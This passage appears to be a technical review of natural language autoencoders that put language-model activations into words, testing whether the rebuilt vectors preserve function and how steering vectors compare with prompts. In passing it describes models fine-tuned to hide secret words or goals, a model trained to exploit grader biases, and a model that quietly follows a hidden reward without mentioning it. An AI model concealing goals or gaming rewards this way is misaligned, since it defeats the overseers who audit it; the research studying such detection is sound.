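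The previous section's retrieval result, 95.7% among 1,000 activations, came from rebuilding each activation from its description and finding the nearest original. Picking one item out of a thousand takes only ten bits, which a text's topic, tone and last word can easily supply. Chalnev treats the result as a check that the cycle works, not as evidence that the descriptions are good.

The descriptions did worse when someone needed a particular fact. On six yes-or-no tasks, Chalnev compared a linear probe on the activation with GPT-5 answering from the description. The last column below gives the share of the probe's advantage over chance that the description kept, taking chance as 50%.

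| Task (activation at the final token) | Probe | Description | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% | 94% |
| past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% | 94% |
| singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% | 83% |
| positive or negative review | 88.5% | 72.5% | 58% |
| gender of a person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% | 36% |
| language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% | 1% |

The failure on language occurred because the verbalizer had trained only on English text. A version that also trained on other languages scored 78.5%. GPT-5 may have caused some of the other losses, since it had to interpret descriptions that were often vague.

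In the clearest case, Chalnev gave Qwen3-8B arithmetic problems such as "4 * 7 = " and took the activation at the final space, just before the answer. There were 50 problems at each of three levels. The descriptions contained the right answer for 46% of the problems with one-digit answers and for none of those with two or three digits. They mostly named the same few numbers, such as 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the problem. The answer's first digit appeared in 52% of the descriptions for two-digit answers, but this measure is lenient, because a description that mentions 12 counts as a match for every answer beginning with 1.

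Halfway through its layers, a model might not have computed the answer yet, so the verbalizer might have had no answer to describe. Chalnev checked this with a linear probe at the same layer and position. The probe correctly predicted the first digit of the two-digit answers every time. The activation therefore contained the digit, or something that determines it, but the description left it out. Even if the probe relied on information identifying the problem rather than a finished answer, the description left that information out too.

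This weakness extends beyond one small experiment. Kantamneni, a co-author of the Anthropic work, has also said that NLAs struggle with numbers, which are the sort of detail they tend to make up. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the public oracles for Qwen3 models performed at or near chance on three tasks where paraphrasing the nearby text could not help, one of them arithmetic. Many of their apparent successes on other tasks came from such paraphrasing.

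The reward probably explains much of this. Like the room in the example of the key, the digit accounts for little of the variation between activations, so getting it wrong lowers the reconstruction score only slightly. An agent that received such a description instead of the activation could identify the operation as multiplication but would have to redo the calculation. However, Chalnev did not put the rebuilt vectors back into Qwen3-8B, so the effect on the model's own answers is untested.

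### More input and a reward for true claims

Bazzani and Mossing (November 2026) tried to fix the losses that come from what the verbalizer is given to read. Their baseline follows Anthropic's recipe, with activations from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Each step uses 256 activations with eight verbalizations each, or about a million texts in total. They then made three changes to this baseline.

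The first gives the verbalizer the activations from 28 layers (8 to 35) at the same position, because some information is easier to read at earlier layers, as the previous section described. The reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24, since rebuilding more layers brought no benefit. With all 28 layers, the verbalizer was better at naming secret words that some models had learned to hide and at detecting concepts injected at layer 12.

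The second change adds a digest of the earlier text. If *h*ₜ is the current activation and *h*ₛ an earlier one, the verbalizer receives one extra vector,

*z* = Σₛ *w*ₛ *V* *h*ₛ, with *w*ₛ proportional to exp(*τ* · cos(*h*ₜ, *K* *h*ₛ))

where training sets the matrices *K* and *V* and the number *τ*. Earlier positions that match the current one under *K* get more weight. This helped the verbalizer identify the period in which a book was written and made little difference elsewhere.

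The third change is 50 further training steps at the end, in which Claude Opus 4.8 reads the source text and four possible continuations, then scores each verbalization from 1 to 9 for accuracy. The score is added to the reconstruction reward and accounts for about half of the variation in the total. Claims about the source text became substantially more accurate. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by becoming vague. It described a blog post listing indie and folk music as a "music listing" with "genre or impression elements". The short phase mostly avoided this but somewhat reduced sensitivity to injected concepts.

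Opus can only grade claims it can check, so the scoring rules neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state. The accuracy reward therefore does not act directly on the claims an auditor most wants to trust, which may or may not improve along with the rest.

The three changes together beat the baseline on most of Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations, but they complicate a round-trip test. A verbalizer that reads 28 layers and a digest of earlier positions may write a fact that the layer-24 activation does not contain. If an experimenter then replaces only the layer-24 activation, the text is no longer a translation of what was replaced, and the replacement could even retain more than 100% of the function. A fair test would either give the verbalizer only one vector or replace everything it read.

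A fourth, separate experiment averaged activations over up to 256 neighboring positions to make long transcripts less work to read. The effect depended on how widely the information was spread. Larger windows made the secret words steadily harder to recover, because each word showed up mainly at the start of the model's turn. Signs that the model had made something up became easier to find as the window grew, until it was longer than the invented passage.

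### More training can make a verbalization less useful

Bazzani and Mossing ran their evaluations throughout training, on 12 runs covering four versions of the method. Everything improved sharply over the first 100 steps. After that, the results diverged, as the previous section described. Scores for injected concepts and secret words rose for most of the run, while scores for a blogger's age stayed about the same. The verbalizations became worse at revealing the period of a book and the method behind a math answer, even though reconstruction kept improving.

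The declines may occur because space is limited. A verbalization in these runs has at most 150 tokens, and the verbalizer gets more reward for using them on whatever moves the rebuilt vector closest to the original. It may drop a remark about eighteenth-century style to fit an extra guess at the next phrase. The last saved version of a verbalizer usually has the best FVE, but an earlier version was better on two of these evaluations. For preserving a particular behavior in verbalizations, it is therefore better to choose a version by testing that behavior than by comparing FVE.

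### What the model knows about an author

The most surprising result in the same work is that Qwen3-8B identified facts about a document's author more accurately from verbalizations of activations than from the document itself. Bazzani and Mossing chose three facts: the age group of a blogger, the period of a book written between 1700 and 1920, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. Each can help a model predict the next word, but assistant training probably does little to teach it to state them. Bazzani and Mossing removed documents that gave the answer away, then asked Qwen3-8B for each fact in 32 phrasings, once with the document and once with verbalizations of activations from four to eight random places in it. Accuracy was higher with the verbalizations for nearly every phrasing.

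Activations computed from the document can't contain more about its author than the document itself does. Claude Opus 4.8, working from the text alone, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B. The verbalizations changed the form of the information. A verbalization that mentions Georgian prose already contains the inference, so the model answering the question only has to convert it into a date.

It is less clear which model made the inference. Qwen3-8B may have inferred the period while reading, so that the activation held the conclusion. Or the activation may have held only traces of style, and the verbalizer, a trained copy of Qwen3-8B, inferred the period from them as it wrote. The warm start could also have helped, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 could see the documents when it wrote those summaries, which may have trained the verbalizer to comment on period and style. But the warm start can't be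 the whole explanation, because the scores rose sharply during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which use no summaries.

This result is good evidence about what activations contain. It shows that verbalizations can bring out information that direct questions to the model mostly miss, and that the same model can use the information once it is in words. It is much weaker evidence that verbalizations preserve the activations' function. The verbalizations replaced a document rather than a vector, and Bazzani and Mossing scored the answers against the truth about the author. A functional test would score them against what the model did with the original activations. Qwen3-8B might carry a writer's native language in its activations without using it to choose the next word.

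A functional version of the experiment could start with a passage of eighteenth-century prose. The experimenter would replace an activation with the vector rebuilt from its verbalization and check whether the model still predicted eighteenth-century words and spellings. If it did, and if a vector rebuilt from a verbalization of modern prose made them less likely, the verbalization would have preserved information about the period in a form the model uses.

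## Putting the rebuilt activation back into the model

A functional test of an NLA requires putting the rebuilt vector back into the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came close to this in two experiments on Claude Opus 4.6. In both, they edited the verbalization before rebuilding the vector from it, to see whether the model's output would change to match the edit.

### From rabbit to mouse

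Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually completes with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Earlier work at Anthropic had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 already represents possible rhymes at the end of the first line. So they translated the activation at the line break, and the verbalization repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

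They then rewrote everything in the verbalization that belonged to the rabbit rhyme. "Rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house", and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original text into a vector *ĥ* and the edited text into a vector *ĥ*′. They took the difference, Δ = *ĥ*′ − *ĥ*, and added it to the activation *h* at the line break and nowhere else:

*h* → *h* + *α* ‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

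Dividing Δ by its length leaves only its direction, and *α* sets the added vector's length relative to the activation's. At *α* = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation.

At that strength and above, no completion ended in "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", which appeared about equally often, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But fewer than 80% of completions ended in either word, because some were partly incoherent. One ended with "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", and another added a note that the line was meant to be slightly humorous. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the steering succeeded only about half the time.

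Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the edit changed the last word without giving the model a new plan for a couplet. The edited text also repeated the word "mouse" many times, so the vector may just have made that word more likely, as a steering vector for weddings makes wedding words more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their other experiment avoids it.

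### From reward to penalty

In this experiment, the user asks for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt (the standing instructions before the conversation) contains a one-line formula that rewards even numbers. Opus 4.6 always gives an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gives an even one and never mentions the reward.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the last character of the formula's closing tag, where the activation strongly encoded the reward. They sampled five verbalizations of it, changed "reward" to "penalty" in each, and averaged the resulting difference vectors. They added the average at that token, sampled an answer, and repeated the procedure ten times with new verbalizations. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than with a random vector. Every answer was still a number, so the vector had not simply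 broken the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that small details of the prompt, the size of the reward and even the numerical details of the computation can change whether Opus prefers even numbers. The experiment also appears not to replicate on Anthropic's public API. The result is best treated as one case in which an edit had the expected effect.

### A belief or an inserted instruction

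The edit did not add the word "odd" or any number, yet the model switched from even numbers to odd ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the verbalization captures the model's belief about its situation before it chooses a number.

Šekrst and Geld accept the effect but draw a weaker conclusion. The difference vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may react to it as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. In that case the experiment shows that the state at that token influences the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition toward a certain output.

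The argument about the missing word "odd" does not rule this out. A written instruction that penalizes even numbers doesn't have to mention odd ones either, and it would also take effect before the model chooses.

The token's position also matters. A model processes text from left to right, and the tag closes before the user has asked for anything. The activation there can represent what the formula means, and perhaps what kind of request might follow, but it can't contain a decision about this request. That makes a disposition toward a particular answer unlikely, but leaves the other two possibilities open. It also means that "the model has just read that even numbers earn a reward" describes the state at least as well as "the model believes it".

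An even simpler explanation is that the vector may only have blurred the formula, which would also produce more odd answers because Opus gives odd numbers whenever the formula is absent. The random vector is a weak control for this, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions will barely overlap with the few that encode the reward. A better control would be a vector built by deleting the reward from the verbalization instead of reversing it. If deletion worked as well as reversal, the word "penalty" would have contributed nothing. The experimenter could also ask for any whole number, so that the model has no reason to default to odd ones.

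The experimenter could directly test whether the edit acts as an inserted instruction by skipping the verbalizer. They would use the reconstructor to turn "Even numbers are rewarded" and "Even numbers are penalized" into vectors, then insert the difference between them at the same token. If this worked just as well, the original result would mainly show that the reconstructor can turn instructions into steering vectors. It would be little evidence that the verbalizer had described this activation correctly.

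### Why adding a difference is a weaker test

In both experiments the original activation stayed in the model, whereas a round-trip test has to remove it. To see what difference this makes, let *e* be the error in the vector rebuilt from the original text, so that *ĥ* = *h* + *e*. The vector rebuilt from the edited text is *ĥ*′ = *h* + *d* + *e*′, where *d* is the change the edit should make and *e*′ is the error. Leaving aside the adjustment of lengths, the model can receive any of these:

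| Intervention | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| adding the difference, at strength *s* | *h* + *s*(*d* + *e*′ − *e*) |
| patching in the edited vector whole | *h* + *d* + *e*′ |
| patching in the unedited vector whole | *h* + *e* |

Most of the text is the same before and after the edit, so the reconstructor makes mostly the same errors both times, and subtraction removes them. For example, the edit didn't change the invented line about a white jacket in the couplet's verbalization, so that line contributes about the same amount to both rebuilt vectors. Omissions don't affect the result either, because the model still has the original activation. A verbalization could therefore misstate or omit nearly everything except the rabbit and still pass.

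Patching in the unedited vector gives no such protection, so the model loses anything it needs that the text leaves out. Of the three interventions, only this one tests whether the words can replace the activation.

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shows that differences between rebuilt vectors can work well even when reconstruction is poor. Reasoning models write out long solutions before answering and often stop to check their work. Vitenko trained an NLA on one such model, Qwen3-1.7B, and took a single correct solution to a competition problem, in which 35 paragraph breaks were followed by expressions of doubt such as "Wait" or "But". At each of these breaks, Vitenko replaced the verbalization's prediction of what came next with a fixed sentence predicting that the solution would continue. Vitenko then averaged the 35 differences between the vectors rebuilt from the original and edited verbalizations,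 and added the resulting direction at paragraph breaks while the model solved other problems.

On GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school math problems, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. On the harder MATH-500, it wrote 31.3% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 3.05 points. Yet the NLA's FVE was only 0.30 on reasoning text, compared with 0.63 on web pages and chats. Subtraction removes the errors that both texts share, and averaging over 35 places reduces the errors that vary between them.

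It is unclear how much the verbalizations themselves contributed. Vitenko did not try hand-written texts in their place. When Vitenko edited verbalizations to predict doubt, the resulting direction did not make the model doubt more, although reversing the "continue" direction did. If the model were responding only to the meaning of the edited words, the doubt edit should have worked too.

Rescaling makes the test even easier to pass, because it hides how far the edit moved the rebuilt vector. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports that, in an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, changing one claim to a false alternative noticeably affected the reconstruction for only about 2% of claims. That figure is a lower bound, since the method misses some real effects, and it comes from changing single claims, whereas the couplet edit changed many words at once. But for a given *α*, the formula scales every difference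 to the same length, so a tiny, noisy difference enters the model as strongly as a large one.

### Patching in the whole vector

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the stricter intervention with the edited couplet. They replaced the activation at the line break entirely:

*h* → ‖*h*‖ *ĥ*′/‖*ĥ*′‖

The new vector has the direction rebuilt from the mouse text and the length of the original activation. Putting it into Opus 4.6 did not change the model's behavior. The same test on Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where the earlier work had located the rhyme planning, consistently produced "mouse".

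Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer three possible reasons why steering Opus only partly succeeded, and suggest that they may also explain the failed patch.

**The replacement may have been made at the wrong layer.** The NLA for Opus uses activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way up, and replacing an activation there affects only the layers above it. If the plan had already formed in lower layers, it could still reach later tokens through the line break's unchanged activations in those layers. The success on Haiku fits this explanation, but that test used a different model as well as a different layer. Patching Opus at several layers would be a cleaner test.

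Another experiment on Haiku 3.5 shows that the layer matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version trained to exploit known biases in the model that graded it. An NLA that read a layer just before the midpoint mentioned the general idea of grading biases, but NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way up named only individual biases.

The plan may be spread across tokens. If other positions also encode the rabbit, replacing one activation leaves the rest in place. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) found this kind of spread in another setting in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They gave two models accounts of moral conflicts, with or without a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong. Much of the suggestion's influence passed through the words of the question and through whitespace and punctuation scattered across the response. An experimenter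 could check for this in the couplet by patching the line break together with the tokens around it.

**The reconstruction may be too inaccurate.** Suppose FVE is 0.7 and unrelated activations have an average cosine of a third, as in the earlier example. A rebuilt vector of length 1 then misses the original by about √(0.3 × 2/3) = 0.45. This error is nearly as long as the steering vector at *α* = 0.5, and most of it points in unintended directions. The intended change *d* may be small compared with the error, and whole patching, unlike steering, can't enlarge it.

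Some of this error would remain even with a perfect reconstructor. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026) shows that the usual training rewards a reconstructor for returning the average direction of all activations that fit a text. If those activations form two groups, the average lies between them and may not resemble any activation the model produces.

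But inaccuracy alone does not explain the Opus result well, because a badly rebuilt vector should have damaged the rabbit plan along with everything else, and the model behaved as before. Opus probably did not need the plan from that activation, either because it had a copy elsewhere or because it could work out the rhyme again from the first line. If so, we would have learned very little by patching in the unedited vector at the same place. The model would have written "rabbit", as it did even with a vector built from a text about a mouse.

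### The missing large-scale test

No published work on NLAs seems to test unedited reconstructions at large scale. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Bazzani and Mossing, and *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* all measure how close the rebuilt vectors are to the originals and what a reader can learn from the text. None reports next-token loss, KL divergence or task accuracy after putting those vectors back into the model.

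Researchers already do this routinely with sparse autoencoders. *SharedSAE* (2026) replaces a layer's activations with rebuilt ones, runs the model, and uses the next-token loss to calculate function retained. The average activation serves as the no-message condition. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recommends using the average activation because it contains what most activations have in common, so the score reflects information specific to each token.

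For an NLA, the experimenter could take 10,000 held-out texts, translate one activation from each, and patch in the unedited reconstruction. This would cost about as much as translating every token of a single 10,000-token transcript. The experimenter should report KL as well as loss, and run the same texts with two other replacements:

- **A vector rebuilt from another text's verbalization.** If this does nearly as well, the model is not using much that is specific to the right verbalization.
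- **A vector rebuilt from the last 12 tokens of the input.** Bazzani and Mossing have already trained a reconstructor for this. If the verbalization preserves no more of the model's behavior than they do, its account of the model's reasoning has added nothing that this test can detect.

The experimenter should also pick positions where substituting the average activation clearly raises the loss. At other positions the model can predict well without the original activation, as Opus apparently did at the line break, so almost any text would pass the test. Replacing several neighboring activations at once would make the test stricter.

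The existing evidence does not settle how well NLAs would do. The numerical code that Kim and colleagues tested on OLMo-2-7B hardly raised the loss, although its FVE was no better than that of many NLAs. Im and colleagues got a much less encouraging result when they trained a small network to edit a model's activations to make it behave as if it had received a different prompt. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, training the network to match the model's output probabilities closed 47.8% of the KL gap between the two prompts, while training it to match the activations closed only 20.4%. On Google's Gemma-4-E4B, matching activations brought them closer to their targets but left the output further from its target than making no edit. Neither experiment passed the activations through words, and a text may lose different information from a numerical code or a trained edit.

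## Replacing a steering vector with a prompt

An experimenter can stop adding a steering vector and write an instruction in the prompt instead. This round trip needs no reconstructor. It goes from vector to text, whereas in the couplet experiment Fraser-Taliente and colleagues went from edited text to a steering vector. The test is demanding because people use one vector on many inputs, so one instruction has to work on all of them.

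The replacement can fail because the verbalizer describes the vector badly. It can also fail because no prompt has the vector's effect, and then even a perfect description would not help.

### How to make a steering vector

Researchers call the usual recipe difference in means. They collect texts that show a behavior (*D*₊) and texts that don't (*D*₋), record an activation from each at a chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other:

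*v* = (average *h* over *D*₊) − (average *h* over *D*₋)

Turner and colleagues made their vector with this recipe, using a single text on each side, "Love" and "Hate". Using many texts averages out accidental differences, such as one word being longer or rarer than its opposite.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) describes the main choices in building a steering vector. The texts can be instructions alone, instructions followed by answers that show the behavior, or answers alone. The activation can be taken from the last token or averaged over all tokens. These choices probably affect translation too. A vector made from instructions may encode something like "be polite", while one made from answers may encode "this text is polite". Both could make a model polite, but only the first would translate into a natural prompt.

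### Putting a direction into words

The logit lens is the simplest way to read a vector. It multiplies the vector by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) applied it to two vectors for hiding a goal given in the system prompt. From about layer 30 upward, the top tokens were about system prompts and strictly following instructions, not the hidden goals. At earlier layers, the top tokens were incoherent.

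The same work also used SelfIE, a method that inserts the vector into a fixed prompt and has a model describe it. The descriptions depended on the vector's strength. At −0.5, the model described external systems of rules for both vectors. At 0.5, the two descriptions differed in style, and at 0.75 they were nearly identical. A vector should therefore be translated at the strength at which it will be used.

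Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLAs can name a steering vector's concept. They used 58 concepts, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 64 pairs of contrasting passages for each. While Qwen3-8B read 48 unrelated web documents, they added each vector at every position of layer 12:

*h* → *h* + *α m v*

Here *v* has length 1 and *m* is the median length of an activation at that layer, so at the usual *α* of 1 the added vector is as long as a typical activation. The verbalizer described the resulting activations, and a judge model checked whether the description was noticeably about the concept. Bazzani and Mossing left out the xylophone vector because it did not make Qwen talk about xylophones. This was sensible, since a verbalizer that named xylophones would have described how the vector was made rather than what it does.

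As described earlier, the verbalizer did worse at layer 24 than at layers closer to the injection. By layer 24, twelve more layers have added output to the stream, so the injected vector probably makes up a smaller part of it. The extra training for accuracy also made the verbalizer less sensitive to injected concepts, perhaps by teaching it to keep to what a document contains.

In this test the verbalizer always received the steering vector mixed into an ordinary activation, and its text described the document as well as the concept.

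### Why a bare direction is harder

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave NLAs vectors made by adding and subtracting activations. They used the released NLAs for four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One experiment used word analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". They took the activations for the first three words and computed

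*h*(queen) + *h*(man) − *h*(king)

If the verbalizer's output follows this arithmetic, it should mention "woman". Across about 30,000 combinations, 80% to 87% of verbalizations named the target word when the activations came from the words' own positions. They almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The third word alone might have suggested the target, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues also looked only at analogies where verbalizing the third word's activation by itself never produced the target. The rate was still 77% to 82%.

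The other experiment used models fine-tuned to keep a secret word, with 20 such models for each original model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at the same token. This difference has the same form as a steering vector. The verbalizations contained the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models, but the success rate depended heavily on the token. It was highest at tokens before the user's message and mostly below 30% at tokens inside it, even with four attempts. The verbalizations also contained "book" and, less often, "song" whatever the secret word was, so the presence of either is little evidence that it is the secret word.

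The analogies are easier for a reason that the arithmetic makes clear. Write each activation as *m* + *x*, where *m* is the average activation and *x* is what sets this one apart. Then

*h*₂ + *h*₃ − *h*₁ = *m* + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − *x*₁

*h*₁ − *h*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂

The analogy vector contains one copy of *m*, as every activation does, but the plain difference contains none. If unrelated activations have an average cosine of a third, *m* accounts for about a third of an activation's squared length. An NLA's verbalizer is trained only on activations that contain *m*, so a vector without it is unlike anything in the training data. Blasi Núñez and colleagues give this as the likely reason that differences are hard to verbalize.

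Rescaling adds to the problem because it enlarges a slight difference between two nearly identical activations, noise included, to the size of a whole activation before it reaches the verbalizer. The verbalizer has also learned to describe passages, which have features such as a genre and a last word that a direction lacks. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, one verbalization began with a "Blog-style article tone" and mentioned unconventional investing only afterward, so using it as a prompt might produce a blog post.

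Further training can help an NLA name the secret word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued training the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on analogies and on differences from six of the secret-keeping models, with a bonus for naming the target. On seven models kept out of training, the share of verbalizations that named the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. For Gemma-3-12B it rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The Qwen verbalizations also became less likely to mention hints, secrets or concealment. In a round trip, a prompt that named the word but left out the concealment would reproduce the wrong behavior.

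### The states that prompts can reach

There might be no prompt that has the steering vector's effect, in which case even a perfect verbalizer would have nothing to write. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability 1, no prompt puts a model in exactly the state that steering does.

A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so one could in principle list all possible prompts. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and position, so the activations that prompts can produce form a countable set. Because the activation space is continuous, a vector drawn at random from it will almost surely not be in that set, just as a random number between 0 and 1 will almost surely not be a fraction.

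But steering vectors come from the same model's activations rather than being chosen at random, so they might land on a reachable point. To address this, the proof treats the model's weights, Θ, as random.

1. Choose a prompt to steer and another prompt that might match it. Let *g*(Θ) be the squared distance between the steered activation of the first and the ordinary activation of the second. It is zero only if they match exactly.
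2. The model's computations are real-analytic in the weights, which means that near every point they equal their Taylor series. So *g* is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.
3. Find a single choice of weights for which *g* is above zero. Mishra and colleagues construct one by setting most weights to zero, so that an activation shows little more than its position or its token. The resulting model is useless, but one example is enough to show that *g* is not zero everywhere.
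4. The weights that produce a match therefore have no volume, and random starting weights will almost surely not be among them. An earlier proof about ordinary prompts showed that a finite number of training steps preserves this kind of property. Since there are only countably many pairs of prompts, the chance that any pair matches is also zero.

Someone could still make the two activations match at one token by using the difference between them as the steering vector. Mishra and colleagues proved that the two runs would then almost surely differ at the next token.

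The proof assumes that the functions inside the layers are real-analytic, as the common GELU function is, and that the starting weights come from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian. It also assumes that the vector is made from at least two texts on each side, that these texts do not all have the same length, and that no position has the same token in every text on one side. Taken literally, this last condition fails for chat models, whose prompts all open with the same marker tokens. That may be easy to fix, because the proof uses the condition only to construct the example in step 3.

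The proof also assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. Rounding leaves a finite number of possible states, so exact matches could happen. The proof covers only prompts made of tokens. Its counting argument doesn't apply to soft prompts, because their vectors can vary continuously.

### Turning steered activations back into prompts

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one gives the right activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. This takes at most one pass through the vocabulary per token, so it is feasible for short prompts.

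In one experiment, the researchers steered the models with a vector for an evil persona and asked them ten questions, such as how to get ahead quickly in a career. Llama recommended setting clear goals and building a network when it wasn't steered, but with the vector it recommended sabotaging anyone who stood in the way.

SipIt recovered the prompts from the ordinary activations in all three models. With steered activations, it failed at the first token every time, because no token produced an activation close to the steered one. Mishra and colleagues then took the nearest token at each position. This usually gave back the original question exactly, and otherwise something close to it. When they ran the resulting prompts, the models always answered as they would without steering. Stronger steering did not change the tokens.

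The nearest prompt by distance therefore lost the vector's entire effect. The fraction of variance explained has the same problem, because closeness doesn't guarantee similar behavior. The activation depends heavily on which token the model is reading, and the vector shifts every position in the same direction, so the best match for a steered word is usually the word itself.

The search was also limited because SipIt assumes that the prompt has the same number of tokens as the original. This excluded any prompt that kept the question and added "Answer as a ruthless person would". Such prompts can produce evil answers, since the persona-vector method uses similar instructions to collect the activations.

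### Different states can give the same behavior

The theorem concerns exact equality, which is far stricter than anything a round-trip test requires. For random vectors it holds at any strength, so even adding one a billionth as long as the activation would almost surely produce a state that no prompt reaches, yet nobody would expect the answers to change. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a prompt that reproduces a vector's behavior. Mishra and colleagues go further than their proof when they write that no real prompt exhibits steered behavior. They leave open how close a prompt can come to a steered state.

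In a preliminary experiment with another steering vector, they showed Llama-3.2-1B a steered answer and told it to copy the text. The model repeated the answer word for word, but its activations still did not match the steered ones.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives a reason to expect that prompts and vectors can often do the same work. It treats both as ways of changing how strongly a model believes that some concept applies, such as that it should play a certain character. By Bayes' rule,

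log odds after the prompt = log odds before it + evidence in the prompt

On this account, a steering vector shifts the first term on the right, and examples in the prompt add to the second. Enough examples could then produce the same odds as the vector, and the same behavior to the extent that behavior depends on that concept. Mishra and colleagues correctly object that the internal states would still differ, but a functional test compares only the receiver's behavior.

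### When a vector has the same effect as a prompt

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, worked out a condition under which a steering vector and a prompt produce exactly the same update inside a model. They looked at one attention head, a single unit of a layer's attention step. For each earlier token *j*, the head computes a weight *a*ⱼ (how much attention the token gets) and a value *v*ⱼ (what it contributes). The output is the weighted average:

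*o* = Σ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ / Σ *a*ⱼ

Adding one prompt token *p* adds *a*ₚ*v*ₚ to the top of the fraction and *a*ₚ to the bottom. Steering changes the weight and value of a token that is already there, say the last token of the input, *n*. The outputs are equal if this token does the work of both:

new weight = *a*ₙ + *a*ₚ

new value = (*a*ₙ*v*ₙ + *a*ₚ*v*ₚ) / (*a*ₙ + *a*ₚ)

If the last token has weight 3 and the prompt token would have weight 1, the steered token needs weight 4, and its value must be three quarters its own and one quarter the prompt token's. One vector that achieves this is

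*r* = ¼ (*h*ₚ − *h*ₙ) + *c z*

The first part mixes in a quarter of the prompt token. The second part uses a direction *z* that affects how much attention the token gets but not its value, and the number *c* sets the weight to 4. This requires that such a direction exist, which it usually should, because a single head's values depend on only a small share of an activation's directions.

This is compatible with Mishra and colleagues' theorem. There may be no prompt that can produce the steered token's activation, but the head that reads it still passes on the same output.

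However, the equivalence holds only for one head in one layer, with all other activations held fixed. Zhu and Zhu note that one vector may not work for every head in a layer. The vector also depends on the attending token. It stays exact for other attending tokens only if they differ in directions that don't affect the match. Otherwise, the error can grow in proportion to the difference. Longer prompts generally add more constraints. Zhu and Zhu do not claim that prompts and vectors are equivalent for a whole model.

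They tested this theory on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, whose attention includes steps that the theory omits. After fitting a vector to imitate a four-token prompt, they changed the reader's activation by different amounts. The error was very small where the theory predicts a match and grew with distance from there. Using more prompt tokens or steering more positions also tended to increase the error. At every layer tested, the vector that imitated a prompt pointed partly in the same direction as the difference-in-means vector for the same behavior (their cosine was positive).

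Zhu and Zhu derive a vector from a prompt. A round trip needs the reverse, which means finding tokens whose weights and values produce a given vector. Because the number of tokens is limited, an exact solution will rarely exist, so the practical question is how closely a prompt can approximate the vector.

### Prompts and vectors on the same behaviors

A prompt is added only at the start of the text, while most steering is applied at every token the model writes. Zhu and Zhu therefore tried steering only the last token of the prompt, or five tokens starting there. They tested four models on five tasks: refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness, and two ways of formatting the final answer to a math problem. The short interventions often kept much of the control that full steering gave, and harmed the models' general abilities less. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards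 Steering without Sacrifice*, likewise found that trained vectors applied only to a few prompt tokens can outperform vectors applied throughout. A vector used this way influences later tokens through attention to the start of the text, as a prompt does, so it may be easier to replace with words.

The two formatting tasks come close to a round trip with a known translation. Zhu and Zhu made each vector by taking activations for math problems with a format instruction and subtracting activations for the same problems without it, so a faithful verbalization should resemble that instruction. Prompting did well at getting the final answer in a LaTeX box, but steering gave stronger control than prompting when the format was plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box their answers anyway, which the plain-text instruction has to overcome. An accurate translation could therefore lose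 some of a vector's effect because the receiver doesn't fully follow it. The comparison somewhat favors steering, because Zhu and Zhu tuned the vector's layer and strength on separate examples.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared the methods on 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. They made each vector from five prompts that encourage the behavior and five that encourage its opposite or a neutral answer, with 20 questions each. The competing prompts simply told the model who or what it was. GPT-4.1 then scored from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers showed the behavior:

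| Type of behavior | Steering vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
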